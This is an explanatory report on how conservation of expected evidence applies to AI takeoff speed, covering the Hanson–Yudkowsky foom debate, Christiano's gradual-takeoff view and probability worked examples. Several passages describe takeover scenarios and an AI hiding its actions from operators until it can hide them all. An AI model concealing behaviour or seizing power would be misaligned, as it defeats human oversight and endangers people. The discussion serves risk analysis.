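# Conservation of expected evidence and slower-than-expected AI takeoff

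## Why the speed of AI takeoff was thought to matter

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who study the dangers of advanced AI have argued since at least 2008 about how long this transition will take, with estimates ranging from minutes to centuries. Many of them also thought that a faster takeoff would be more dangerous. If a sudden takeoff would have been bad news about humanity's chances, then its absence must be, on balance, good news, and people who see AI improving more gradually than they feared have some reason to be less afraid.

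A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A person's catastrophe estimate is their credence that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity; people in the field often call it p(doom). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months and comes with little warning, because AI has had little effect on the world beforehand. A gradual takeoff takes years, and weaker but already very useful systems come first. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI systems. It could take a weekend or a decade, and "foom" is the informal name for its most abrupt form.

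Other writers use other labels. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, defines a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. Those who argued for a "slow" takeoff in 2018 and 2021 mostly meant one that would take years, which is a gradual takeoff in the sense above and a moderate one in Bostrom's categories.

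### The dispute from 2008 to 2021

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for some years, debated the matter on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. According to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, this exchange took place in late 2008, and the two debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011.

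Hanson expected AI to change the world much as farming and industry had. Scott Alexander summarizes this view in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*: many people invent and improve many things over decades or centuries, each invention gives the next inventor somewhere to start, and nobody can point to the day when industrialization happened. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objected to the comparison. Grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together, he wrote, already nearly settles the argument. Hanson replied that his concepts came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades.

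Yudkowsky's own case rested on feedback from self-improvement. Hanson tried to restate it in *AI Go Foom*, a post of 10 November 2008. In his version, a machine can rewrite its own source code and redesign its hardware, while humans understand their brains too poorly to do much more than think new thoughts. A self-improving mind makes slow progress at first and faster progress as it gets smarter. The machine therefore grows faster than any human brain can and eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If its growth advantage is large enough, a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being smart enough to take over the world.

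In *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky compared an AI that rewrites its own algorithms to an investor who reinvests the interest on a bond. Without reinvestment, interest accumulates linearly, y = m·t, where t is time and m is the rate of return. With reinvestment, wealth grows in proportion to its current size, dy/dt = m·y, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(m·t). Unlike the investor, the AI may also raise its own rate of return. Yudkowsky thought such a process would either peter out, once improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or go "FOOM". Anything in between would require diminishing returns to follow exactly the right law, which he considered unlikely.

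One reader pointed out in the comments that m can take any value, and that no special value separates fast from slow. This is true of the equation, since a quantity that obeys it doubles every 0.69/m units of time. An m of 0.7 per day gives a doubling every day, and an m of 0.07 per year gives one every ten years. The belief that AI would improve quickly rested on Yudkowsky's judgement of how self-improvement works. He presented it as a judgement, and did not think that any mathematics could quantitatively predict the trajectory of a hard takeoff.

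Bostrom developed the idea at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a slow takeoff would leave humanity time to adapt and respond, but that in a fast one "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Hanson complained in a 2017 Overcoming Bias post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, that Bostrom had basically assumed a fast takeoff and that almost nobody was still assessing how likely it was.

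By then Paul Christiano had become a new advocate of the case for a gradual takeoff. He is a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems whose aims fit those of the people they serve. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will make the worse version earlier. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would still transform economies and armies, so superintelligence would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He proposed a measure of gradual takeoff: world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At present a doubling takes about 25 years. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

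In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the matter directly in a written exchange that they later published. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until everybody fell over dead within seconds. He disputed the inference that similar technology has similar impact, saying that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology of humans but less than 10 percent of their effect on the world. He also argued that the world might end before regulators allowed driverless cars on the road. An AI that could hide most but not all of its actions, he said, would wait until it could hide all of them, so the intermediate stage might exist without anyone seeing its effects.

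Christiano replied to the chimpanzee argument that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology or doing science, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies want useful systems at every step, and he thought they were unlikely to leave such an easy gain unused for years. He similarly argued that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it. Yudkowsky accepted that deliberate effort might change the curve of progress, but he saw no reason to conclude that the curve would be smooth. He thought Christiano was treating smoothness as the default when it was one specific forecast among many.

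Alexander came to think that the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight. He also noticed how freely both men cited precedents. Yudkowsky cited Bitcoin, the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers, while Christiano cited chess engines, ships and the Industrial Revolution. With so many precedents, history could support either side, so the actual course of AI development was unusually valuable as evidence.

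### Why a sudden jump looked more dangerous

If weak AI systems come years before strong ones, engineers can test the weak ones, learn from failures that people survive and try again, and governments have time to notice what is happening. In a fast takeoff, as Alexander describes it, transformative AI arrives while conventional wisdom still puts it thirty years away. Researchers would have had to prepare every safety method in advance, without testing any of them on such a system. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the worry to laws and institutions, which would have to cope with the consequences far faster than they were designed to.

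A sudden jump might also leave a single system in control. Hanson, who doubted that this would happen, explained the danger in his 2017 post. Most firms, cities and nations are already much more powerful than most individuals, and smarter too, yet they remain largely under control. Outsiders restrain them through law, competition, social norms and politics, rather than by inspecting their motives. They can sue a rogue organisation, stop trading with it or form coalitions against it. These checks work because no organisation is more powerful than everyone else combined. In a foom, a small team and its AI find one big improvement, use it to find the next, and within hours to months become more effective than the rest of the world put together at some decisive task such as theft or innovation. Nobody would then be strong enough to hold the system in check, and safety would depend on whether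 its designers had got it right at the start.

Hanson pointed out that this scenario requires one small project to outrun all the others combined. Machines could soon become much smarter than people, and an economy full of them could grow very fast, without that happening. Since he thought the scenario improbable, he concluded that working on AI risk at that time might have much less social value than its supporters believed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he still held that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the problem, because people would know more about it later. His worry about AI rose and fell with his credence in foom, and the rest of this report depends on that pattern of reasoning.

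Some people saw risks in a gradual takeoff too. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that years of harmless AI may convince everyone that the warnings were alarmist, and that a society which depends on AI will be reluctant to switch it off. Small risks can also add up. If each of twenty successive systems had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 33 percent. Alexander noted that a fast takeoff even has an advantage, because one careful team could do everything right without having to persuade a dozen governments. The essay still concludes, with hesitation, that a slow takeoff is safer, which was the usual opinion.

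### The argument from gradual progress

Conservation of expected evidence is the theorem that a person's present credence equals the probability-weighted average of their possible later credences. If seeing a sudden takeoff would have raised someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, they must expect the other possible outcomes to lower it on average. If gradual progress is one of the outcomes that would lower it, a person who sees gradual progress should become less pessimistic.

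The "if" in the last step matters because there is more than one alternative to a sudden takeoff. Progress may also stall, which could account for much of the good news.

The argument concerns whether a person's beliefs are consistent. It does not by itself show whether AI is dangerous or how gradual progress has been. Someone who lowers their probability that AI is dangerous from 0.9 to 0.8 can have consistent beliefs, and so can someone who lowers it from 0.1 to 0.05, although they disagree greatly about the risk.

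Some people treated a fast takeoff as a large part of the danger, have not seen one, and give the same catastrophe estimate as before. They may have failed to update. Or they may have updated and then received other bad news that raised the estimate again by a similar amount. An outside observer can't tell which happened from the unchanged estimate alone.

An estimate of AI risk may also stay the same when takeoff is slower than expected if it never depended on speed. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, cites Christiano as someone who did not consider foom highly likely and still thought alignment work urgent. But a person can consider the work urgent at almost any level of pessimism, so the example does not settle how Christiano's catastrophe estimate should have changed. Yudkowsky's remarks in 2021 are more relevant. He allowed that the operators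 of some weaker system might notice it hiding its bad behaviour, become alarmed and try to fix it. He thought they would fail, and that if they then held back, somebody else would go ahead and destroy the world anyway. Someone who expects that to happen with or without a warning has much less to learn from the pace of progress than Hanson did.

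## The theorem: expected evidence must balance

Conservation of expected evidence follows from the basic rules of probability in a few lines. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "this patient has the infection", and let E be a possible observation. P(H) is a person's current credence in H. P(H|E), the probability of H given E, is the credence they should have after observing E, and P(H|not-E) is the credence they should have if E does not occur.

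### The proof and the size rule

Either E occurs or it doesn't, so the cases in which H is true fall into two groups:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals P(E) × P(H|E), and the same holds for not-E. Therefore:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not-E) × P(H|not-E)

The left-hand side is the present credence. The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later credences, each weighted by its probability. The theorem is that the two sides are equal, which is a case of the law of total expectation.

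A little more algebra gives the size of each change. P(E) and P(not-E) add up to 1, so P(H) equals P(E) × P(H) + P(not-E) × P(H). Subtracting this from both sides leaves:

0 = P(E) × [P(H|E) − P(H)] + P(not-E) × [P(H|not-E) − P(H)]

Each square bracket holds a change in credence. If E would raise the credence, the first term is positive and the second has to be negative. Rearranging gives the size rule:

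P(H) − P(H|not-E) = [P(E) / P(not-E)] × [P(H|E) − P(H)]

The fall in probability from not seeing E equals the rise that seeing E would have caused, multiplied by the odds of E. If E had a one in ten chance, its odds were 1 to 9, and the fall is a ninth of the rise. If E had a nine in ten chance, the fall is nine times the rise.

With three or more possible outcomes, the probability-weighted changes in credence must still add up to zero. If one outcome would raise the credence, at least one other must lower it, but a third could do either. This matters for AI because a sudden takeoff has more than one alternative.

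Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10 percent chance of an infection and orders a test that detects 80 percent of infections and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the infection, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 900 healthy patients, 90 also test positive. So 80 of the 170 patients who test positive have the infection, or 47 percent, compared with 20 of the 830 who test negative, or 2.4 percent. A positive result therefore raises the doctor's credence by 37 percentage points, and a negative result lowers it by 7.6. The odds of a positive result are 170 to 830, or about 0.205, and 0.205 × 37 is about 7.6, as the size rule requires.

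If the infection is going round and the doctor starts at 60 percent, a positive result on the same test raises her estimate to 92 percent and a negative one lowers it to 25 percent. The fall is now slightly larger than the rise because she thought a positive result was slightly more likely than a negative one.

Suppose instead that she starts at 10 percent and thinks a positive result would take her to 47 percent, but a negative one would leave her at 10 because the test misses some infections. Her average later credence would then be about 16 percent, when it must equal the 10 percent she started with. The missed infections weaken a negative result, but it is still evidence against infection, since a healthy patient is 4.5 times as likely as an infected one to test negative.

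That 4.5 is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. A positive result is eight times as probable if the patient has the infection, so it turns odds of 1 to 9 into 8 to 9, which is the same 47 percent. Under each hypothesis the probabilities of a positive and a negative result add up to 1, so if infection makes a positive result more probable, it must make a negative result less probable, and a negative result is therefore evidence against infection.

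### Evidence that could only condemn

Yudkowsky gave the theorem its present name in a 2007 blog post that opened with the witch trials of the seventeenth century. The German Jesuit Friedrich Spee attacked these trials in the *Cautio Criminalis*, published anonymously in 1631. According to German History in Documents and Images, courts commonly condemned the accused whether they confessed or denied guilt. In the English translation on Sacred Texts, Spee describes how accusers treated a typical victim's bad life as proof against her, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly hide behind a show of virtue. Yudkowsky also cites Spee's account that accusers took both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt, and that a woman who heard of the charge against her condemned herself whether she fled or stayed.

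If a bad life and a good life both raise the probability that Gaia is a witch, then both possible later credences are higher than the present one, so their weighted average cannot equal it, which violates the theorem. The judges could consistently have treated a good life as a sign of witchcraft only if they had treated a bad life as a sign of innocence. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the claim that an absence of sabotage showed that a Japanese-American fifth column, a hidden network of saboteurs, existed. To be consistent, anyone who believed this would have had to treat actual sabotage as evidence against the network.

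He also explained why people get away with such reasoning. Gaia led only one life, so anyone watching her trial would hear only one half of the dilemma, which might sound plausible. The inconsistency appears only when somebody asks the judges what they would have concluded from the opposite facts, which is one reason for scientists to write down their predictions before an experiment. In 2023 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk, recalled that five years earlier he had overheard someone worried about AI say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort. Carlsmith noted that the remark was offhand, but also that evidence does not work that way.

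So nobody can design an investigation that they should expect, on average, to strengthen their belief. They can still choose how much their credence might move. If someone is 50 percent confident that a ball is under a cup, lifting the cup will move their credence to either 0 or 100 percent, but the average they should expect beforehand is still 50 percent.

Yudkowsky later wrote something that seems to break the rule. He described learning about a subject, changing his mind, and realising that almost any specific fact would have moved him the same way. *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”*, a 2022 LessWrong post, gives a short proof that this is an application of the theorem. If nearly every fact you might learn would move you towards H, your present credence in H is too low, and you should raise it before you learn any of them. One commenter gave the example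 of a project plan, where any particular setback would make a planner expect a later finish. Most planners would agree that some setback is likely, yet they plan as if there will be none. Another commenter pointed out the one exception, which is that the present credence may be right if a few rare facts would move it a long way in the other direction.

In the theorem, "not-E" means failing to observe E, for whatever reason, which is different from observing that E is false. Abram Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the example of checking whether he is dreaming. When he is awake, he can look around, consider the question properly and conclude that he is awake. When he is asleep, he almost never does the check, so it practically never returns the answer "dreaming". Demski argues that it is still a test, because a "yes" requires only the possibility of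 getting no answer. Completing the check is good evidence that he is awake, and not having completed one is evidence that he is asleep. The second kind of evidence is usually weak, because awake people seldom check either.

### Trusting a later self

The theorem concerns someone who will find out whether E occurred and will respond correctly. Philosophers have asked more broadly how much weight people should give now to the opinions they expect to hold later. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle gives a strict answer, which is that your credence in a claim now, conditional on your later having credence x in it, should be x. A person who obeys this for every x satisfies conservation of expected evidence, because their present credence is then the average of their possible later ones. Reflection is a stronger requirement, since each possible later opinion has to be trustworthy on its own.

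There are good counterexamples. Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk and convinced that he can drive perfectly, but he should not believe it now. Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year, but that gives him no reason to doubt it today. Elga (2007) distinguishes the two cases in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Bob has reason to distrust his later judgement, while Joe does not distrust his but has information now that he will lack then.

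For cases like Joe's, Elga amends the principle. He starts from a weather forecaster whose judgement he trusts completely but who doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He shouldn't adopt her 5 percent chance of rain. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a guru, and proposes that people treat their future selves as gurus:

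P(H | I have P′ at time t) = P′(H | X)

Here P′ is the later set of credences, and X is whatever the person knows now and will not know at t. Given Joe's present memory of eating sushi, his future self would be confident that he ate it, so Joe should be confident too. A further amendment covers people who lose track of the time. Someone without a watch, waiting for a train that will arrive in exactly an hour if it arrives at all, may start to doubt after fifty-five minutes that it is coming, because for all they know the hour has already passed. They can foresee this doubt at the start, but that gives them no reason to doubt then.

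Elga thinks it is seldom reasonable to defer completely to a forecaster or to one's future self. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy, and he would judge his future self the same way. So people should be guided by their expected later opinions to the extent that they trust the judgement behind them. Carlsmith makes a similar exception for someone afraid of flying, who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise once they board the plane and shouldn't raise it beforehand. He mostly trusts his later self about AI, who will have seen much more of what happened.

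### When a change of mind is predictable

The theorem allows people to predict the direction in which their beliefs will probably move. Someone who is nearly sure of a universal law will probably see no counterexample tomorrow and become slightly more confident. This small, very probable rise balances a large, very improbable fall. People often think the theorem rules out such predictions. Demski lists this as the first of six mistakes and claims mathematical certainty that it is one. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes a public remark by Yudkowsky that a sane person's beliefs would follow a "random epistemic walk" while other people update slowly in predictable directions. Lewis replies that the theorem fixes only the average of the possible later credences, so their distribution can be arbitrarily lopsided.

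Questions with a deadline are the simplest examples. Suppose a war has a 1 percent chance of breaking out in any given month, and a forecaster estimates the probability that it will break out before a deadline one year away. The estimate starts at 11.4 percent. If the first month passes peacefully, it falls to 10.5 percent, and the forecaster was 99 percent sure in advance that this would happen. There was also a 1 percent chance that war would break out and the estimate would jump to 100 percent. A forecaster who went straight to zero because the estimate was likely to fall would be overconfident.

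Lewis argues that drift is common even without a deadline. In January 2022 forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60 percent chance of re-election as French president. Someone who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour him more often than not, because they thought he would probably win. Good news might raise their estimate to 63 percent and bad news might lower it to 54. The two balance if good news is twice as likely as bad. They should still update when the good news they expected arrives, because they had not been certain of it.

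Carlsmith's main example, from 2023, is someone who is 80 percent sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". This person puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Their overall estimate is therefore 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. They can be 80 percent sure that this estimate will rise by 8 points because they also accept a 20 percent chance that it will fall by 32.

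In the war and Macron examples, the person's credence will most likely move towards the outcome they already think probable. In the GPT-6 example, the person will most likely grow more worried about a catastrophe, even though they think it slightly less likely than not. Carlsmith shows how this can happen with a simpler example, which the researcher Katja Grace suggested to him. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so one mile downstream. One in ten such waterfalls is big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8 percent. Most likely you will reach the first mile and see no sign, and your credence in dying will rise to 10 percent, although you expect to survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably safe is in a similar position. They can expect to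 grow more worried as AI advances and to calm down later, provided they cannot tell early on whether it will be safe.

The theorem limits how far such a drift can be expected to go. Credences can't be negative, so if there were more than a 50 percent chance that yours would double, your average later credence would be higher than your present one. In general, the chance that a credence will ever grow x-fold is at most 1 in x. Someone with a catastrophe estimate of 1 percent should give at most a 10 percent chance to it ever reaching 10 percent. Likewise, someone who is 90 percent sure of catastrophe should give at most a 50 percent chance to that estimate ever falling to 80 percent, because that would double their credence in survival from 10 to 20 percent.

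People whose estimate of AI risk rises year after year are often told to notice the trend and "just update all the way". The LessWrong post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives a model in which the slow rise is correct. In the model, either someone finds a solution to alignment at some random time or AI destroys humanity. Each year without a solution is slight evidence for the bad outcome, and a convincing solution would bring the estimate down sharply, so jumping to the apparent end of the trend would be a mistake. The advice does fit someone whose confidence rested on one particular obstacle to dangerous AI, if that obstacle has turned out not to exist.

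A commenter on that post adds a case in which the trend should make people move their belief back. If many acquaintances announce one after another that the same piece of evidence has convinced them of something, a listener who updates a little each time may count that evidence repeatedly. The listener's belief has then overshot, and extending the trend would take it further from the truth.

Even a good record of being ahead of the crowd proves little about forecasting skill. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is a well-calibrated 90 percent, and someone who says 99 percent every time. Nine of the ten events happen, so the consensus moves towards this person nine times out of ten. But Lewis shows that this person has the worse Brier score, 0.196 against 0.180 for the consensus, where lower is better. The score is the average, over all the questions, of the squared error in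 the probability that the event will happen plus the squared error in the probability that it won't.

Finding out whether people update too slowly takes statistics. Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) derives a test from the theorem. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is defined as p × (1 − p), where p is the credence, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose you will see two fair coins tossed one after the other, and p is your credence that both will land heads. You start at 1/4, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, you drop to 0, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, you go to 1/2 and then to 0 or 1, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the reduction in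 uncertainty, since you end up certain either way.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that, on average, their forecasts moved about 20 percent more than their gains in certainty justified. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a single series of very small changes is never enough to reject the hypothesis that a person is updating correctly. So one person's slowly rising estimate of the probability of catastrophe can't by itself show that they are updating too slowly.

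Their equation also implies that many small changes can be reasonable. Someone who starts at 50 percent and always moves one point at a time will need 2,500 moves on average to reach certainty. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa argues that a rational person might well change their catastrophe estimate by a point in most weeks, although he doesn't recommend consciously trying to.

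### Testimony and new arguments

The rest of Demski's list concerns what people conclude from one another's words. One mistake is to ignore whatever a clever advocate says because the advocate chose the conclusion in advance. Demski points out that anyone who followed this rule strictly would have to ignore a valid mathematical proof whenever its author had only looked for proofs on one side. He once followed the rule himself, with an exception for proofs, and now thinks he was throwing out usable evidence merely because somebody had selected it. He suggests instead estimating how convincing a case such an advocate could be expected to make. To keep expected evidence in balance, a better case than that should raise your credence and a worse one should lower it, even if it sounds favourable.

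Demski is less sure about the others. Some people fall silent whenever they notice an incentive to say a particular thing, because they think it makes their word worthless. He thinks this goes too far, since one incentive seldom determines what a person will say. Others assume that anyone who can't give a reason for a belief must be wrong, although people can have good reasons they can't put into words. And some argue that everyone who trusts their own reasoning should lower their confidence, because such people are often overconfident. Demski answers that a credence should depend on everything a person knows about their reasoning, and that the broad category "trusts their own reasoning" leaves most of it out. He gives a probability of more than 80 percent that this holds in over 90 percent of realistic cases.

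The proof does not cover changes of mind that come from thinking of an argument or noticing a mistake. It assumes that a person has already worked out every consequence of what they know, so that only an observation can change their credences. Real people have not done this. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would arrive by then at 65 percent. Together these figures implied about a 92 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe if such AI did arrive. When he thought about what it would be like to face such machines, he found that he was not nearly so confident, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

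By the rule about doubling, he should have given this less than an even chance of happening. He wondered whether he had since received enough bad news to justify it, and was willing to conclude that the first number had been wrong. He thought keeping a bad estimate to look consistent would be worse than saying "oops".

The theorem still applies to arguments to some extent. Lewis points out that a forecaster who plans to spend more time on a question can expect their forecast to improve even if no new data arrive. If they can also tell which way more thought is likely to move their forecast, and how far, their credence should already equal the average of those possible results. An argument that nobody has thought of yet is harder to allow for in advance, and discovering it can move an estimate up or down without any change in the world.

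## The argument applied to takeoff, premise by premise

Applied to AI takeoff, conservation of expected evidence gives an argument with three premises:

1. Seeing a fast takeoff would have raised your catastrophe estimate.
2. You gave both a fast takeoff and a gradual one some probability.
3. You have learned that takeoff is gradual.

So your catastrophe estimate must fall.

Let C stand for catastrophe, F for a fast takeoff and G for a gradual one, and suppose for the moment that takeoff must be one or the other. Your starting estimate is then an average of two conditional estimates:

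P(C) = P(F) × P(C|F) + P(G) × P(C|G)

By the first premise, P(C|F) is higher than P(C). By the second, both weights are above zero. An average that is lower than one of its two parts must be higher than the other, so P(C|G) is lower than P(C). By the third premise, P(C|G) is now your estimate. Subtracting P(C|G) from both sides gives the size of the fall:

P(C) − P(C|G) = P(F) × [P(C|F) − P(C|G)]

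The term in square brackets is the extra danger you attach to a fast takeoff. Your estimate should fall by that amount multiplied by how likely you thought a fast takeoff was.

The second premise is easy to meet. Even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. If someone were literally certain of a fast takeoff, their credences would give them no guidance about a world in which takeoff was gradual, because the formula for P(C|G) would require dividing by zero.

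The first premise doesn't hold for everyone. Someone may think a gradual takeoff is more dangerous, perhaps because years of harmless AI would make people careless. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 70 percent after a gradual takeoff and 50 percent after a fast one, and think the two are equally likely, their overall estimate is 60 percent. Learning that takeoff is gradual should raise it to 70 percent.

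### How far the estimate must fall

Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent if takeoff is fast and 50 percent if it is gradual. They disagree only about how likely a fast takeoff is. Anna gives it 80 percent, so her estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82 percent. Ben gives it 10 percent, so his estimate is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50, or 54 percent.

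Then both learn that takeoff is gradual. Anna must drop from 82 to 50 percent, and Ben from 54 to 50.

We can picture Anna's beliefs as 100 equally likely futures. In 80 of them takeoff is fast, and 72 of those end in catastrophe. In the other 20 takeoff is gradual, and 10 of those end in catastrophe. When she learns that takeoff is gradual, she has to discard the 80 fast futures, which include 72 of the 82 that end in catastrophe. Ben has to discard only 10 fast futures.

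The same two conditional estimates give these results for other levels of confidence:

| Credence in a fast takeoff | Starting catastrophe estimate | Rise on learning that takeoff is fast | Fall on learning that it is gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 36 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 70% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 80% | 82% | 8 points | 32 points |
| 95% | 88% | 2 points | 38 points |

So the people who were most confident of a fast takeoff should change their estimates the most. Anna's estimate would be 40 points higher after a fast takeoff than after a slow one. She might still conclude that the speed of takeoff makes little difference to her, because a fast takeoff would have raised her original estimate by only 8 points. That rise is small because she expected a fast takeoff and had already included most of the difference in her estimate.

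Anna and Ben also end up with the same estimate. They began 28 points apart only because they disagreed about speed, so the gap should close once they both know the speed. If they remain 28 points apart, either one of them has not updated or they never agreed about the danger of a gradual takeoff.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith uses a bet about GPT-6 to show what goes wrong when someone's later credence doesn't match the one they planned to have. The same bet can be applied to takeoff. Suppose Anna promises that, if takeoff is gradual, she will sell for 60 dollars a ticket that pays 100 dollars in the event of catastrophe. She currently thinks the ticket would then be worth 50 dollars, so she expects to profit. Takeoff is gradual, but she keeps her estimate of catastrophe at 82 percent, and now has to sell for 60 dollars a ticket she values at 82 dollars. Carlsmith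 sets aside the problem that nobody could collect on such a ticket, but the bet still shows that Anna's earlier and later credences are inconsistent with each other.

She may have a good reason for the mismatch, because she will have learned more than the speed of takeoff. The 50 percent chance of catastrophe she gave for a gradual takeoff was an average over the ways it might go. Suppose she and Ben both thought that, in a gradual takeoff, governments would be equally likely to heed the early warnings or ignore them, and that the chance of catastrophe would be 30 percent if they heeded them and 70 percent if they ignored them. If takeoff is gradual and governments ignore the warnings, both should be at 70 percent. That is a fall of 12 points for Anna and a rise of 16 for Ben, so the same facts should make her more hopeful and him more afraid.

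### Why near-certainty is only a partial excuse

Some people are so sure of catastrophe that no news about takeoff could have made them much surer. By the size rule, the fall from learning G equals the rise that F would have caused, multiplied by the odds of F. An estimate cannot rise above 100 percent, so the rise is at most 1 − P(C). This puts a ceiling on the fall:

P(C) − P(C|G) ≤ [P(F) / P(G)] × (1 − P(C))

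Suppose someone's catastrophe estimate is 98 percent. If they thought fast and gradual takeoff equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1 and a gradual takeoff can lower the estimate by at most 2 points. If they were 90 percent confident of a fast takeoff, the odds are 9 to 1 and the estimate can fall by as much as 18 points. The full 18-point fall occurs if they considered catastrophe certain after a fast takeoff and 80 percent likely after a gradual one, since 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98.

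The ceiling limits how much a person's credence in survival can grow when they learn that takeoff is gradual. It can grow by a factor of at most 1 divided by the probability they gave to a gradual takeoff. If they gave it one chance in two, a 2 percent credence in survival can rise to at most 4 percent, and if they gave it one chance in ten, to at most 20 percent. This follows from the rule that a credence has at most a 1 in x chance of growing x-fold.

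So "I was already at 98 percent" is not a complete reply, because it leaves out how surprised the person should be that takeoff is gradual. Suppose they were nearly certain of catastrophe because they were nearly certain of a fast takeoff. Seeing a fast takeoff could have raised their estimate only slightly, but the drop after seeing a gradual one equals that small rise multiplied by the odds they gave to a fast takeoff. Those odds were high, so the drop may still be large.

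The ceiling is only an upper limit, and a person at 98 percent need not lower their estimate at all if they thought a gradual takeoff just as deadly as a fast one. If they were 90 percent confident of a fast takeoff and their estimate fell by only one point on learning that it was gradual, they must have put catastrophe at 97 percent after a gradual takeoff and about 98.1 percent after a fast one. These beliefs are consistent, but a person who holds them should not have offered the speed of takeoff as a main reason for alarm.

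The same formula applies to people with moderate estimates. *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* gives Shapira's estimates as 50 percent for doom and 10 percent for foom. Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, describes his worldview as Yudkowskian, but his low credence in foom puts him close to Ben. If he learned that there would be no foom, his estimate of doom could fall by at most (0.1 / 0.9) × 50, or about 5.6 points. He may give a higher probability to fast takeoffs in general, which would raise the limit. Even so, most of his worry must concern worlds without foom.

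### Would a sudden takeoff have counted as vindication?

The first premise is about what someone would have thought if events had gone differently. Asking them afterwards is unreliable, because they know the outcome and have a reputation to protect. It is more useful to ask whether they would have cited a sudden takeoff as vindication. Suppose an obscure laboratory had gone in one weekend from a mediocre chatbot to a machine that outperformed all of science. If they would have said this was what they had warned about, they can't now treat the fact that it didn't happen as irrelevant.

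Sometimes no imagination is needed, because people have already claimed smaller surprises as support. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached a superhuman level at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. It was the strongest version of AlphaGo to date. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the dispute with Hanson.

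Yudkowsky had several reasons. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge about each subject would keep AI from improving quickly in many subjects at once, yet AlphaGo Zero played better after discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson also expected AI to depend on components from many companies, so that no single laboratory would pull far ahead, but DeepMind had built something much simpler that others could not easily copy. Progress had also been fast. In two years computer Go had gone from programs that could not come close to beating a professional to programs that no human could challenge. Yudkowsky wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

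He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its improvement. He thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own view was. If rapid progress at Go raised his credence in a fast takeoff, conservation of expected evidence requires that slower progress would have lowered it. He had also accepted that a narrow program with no ability to improve itself could provide evidence about the speed of takeoff well before any takeoff began.

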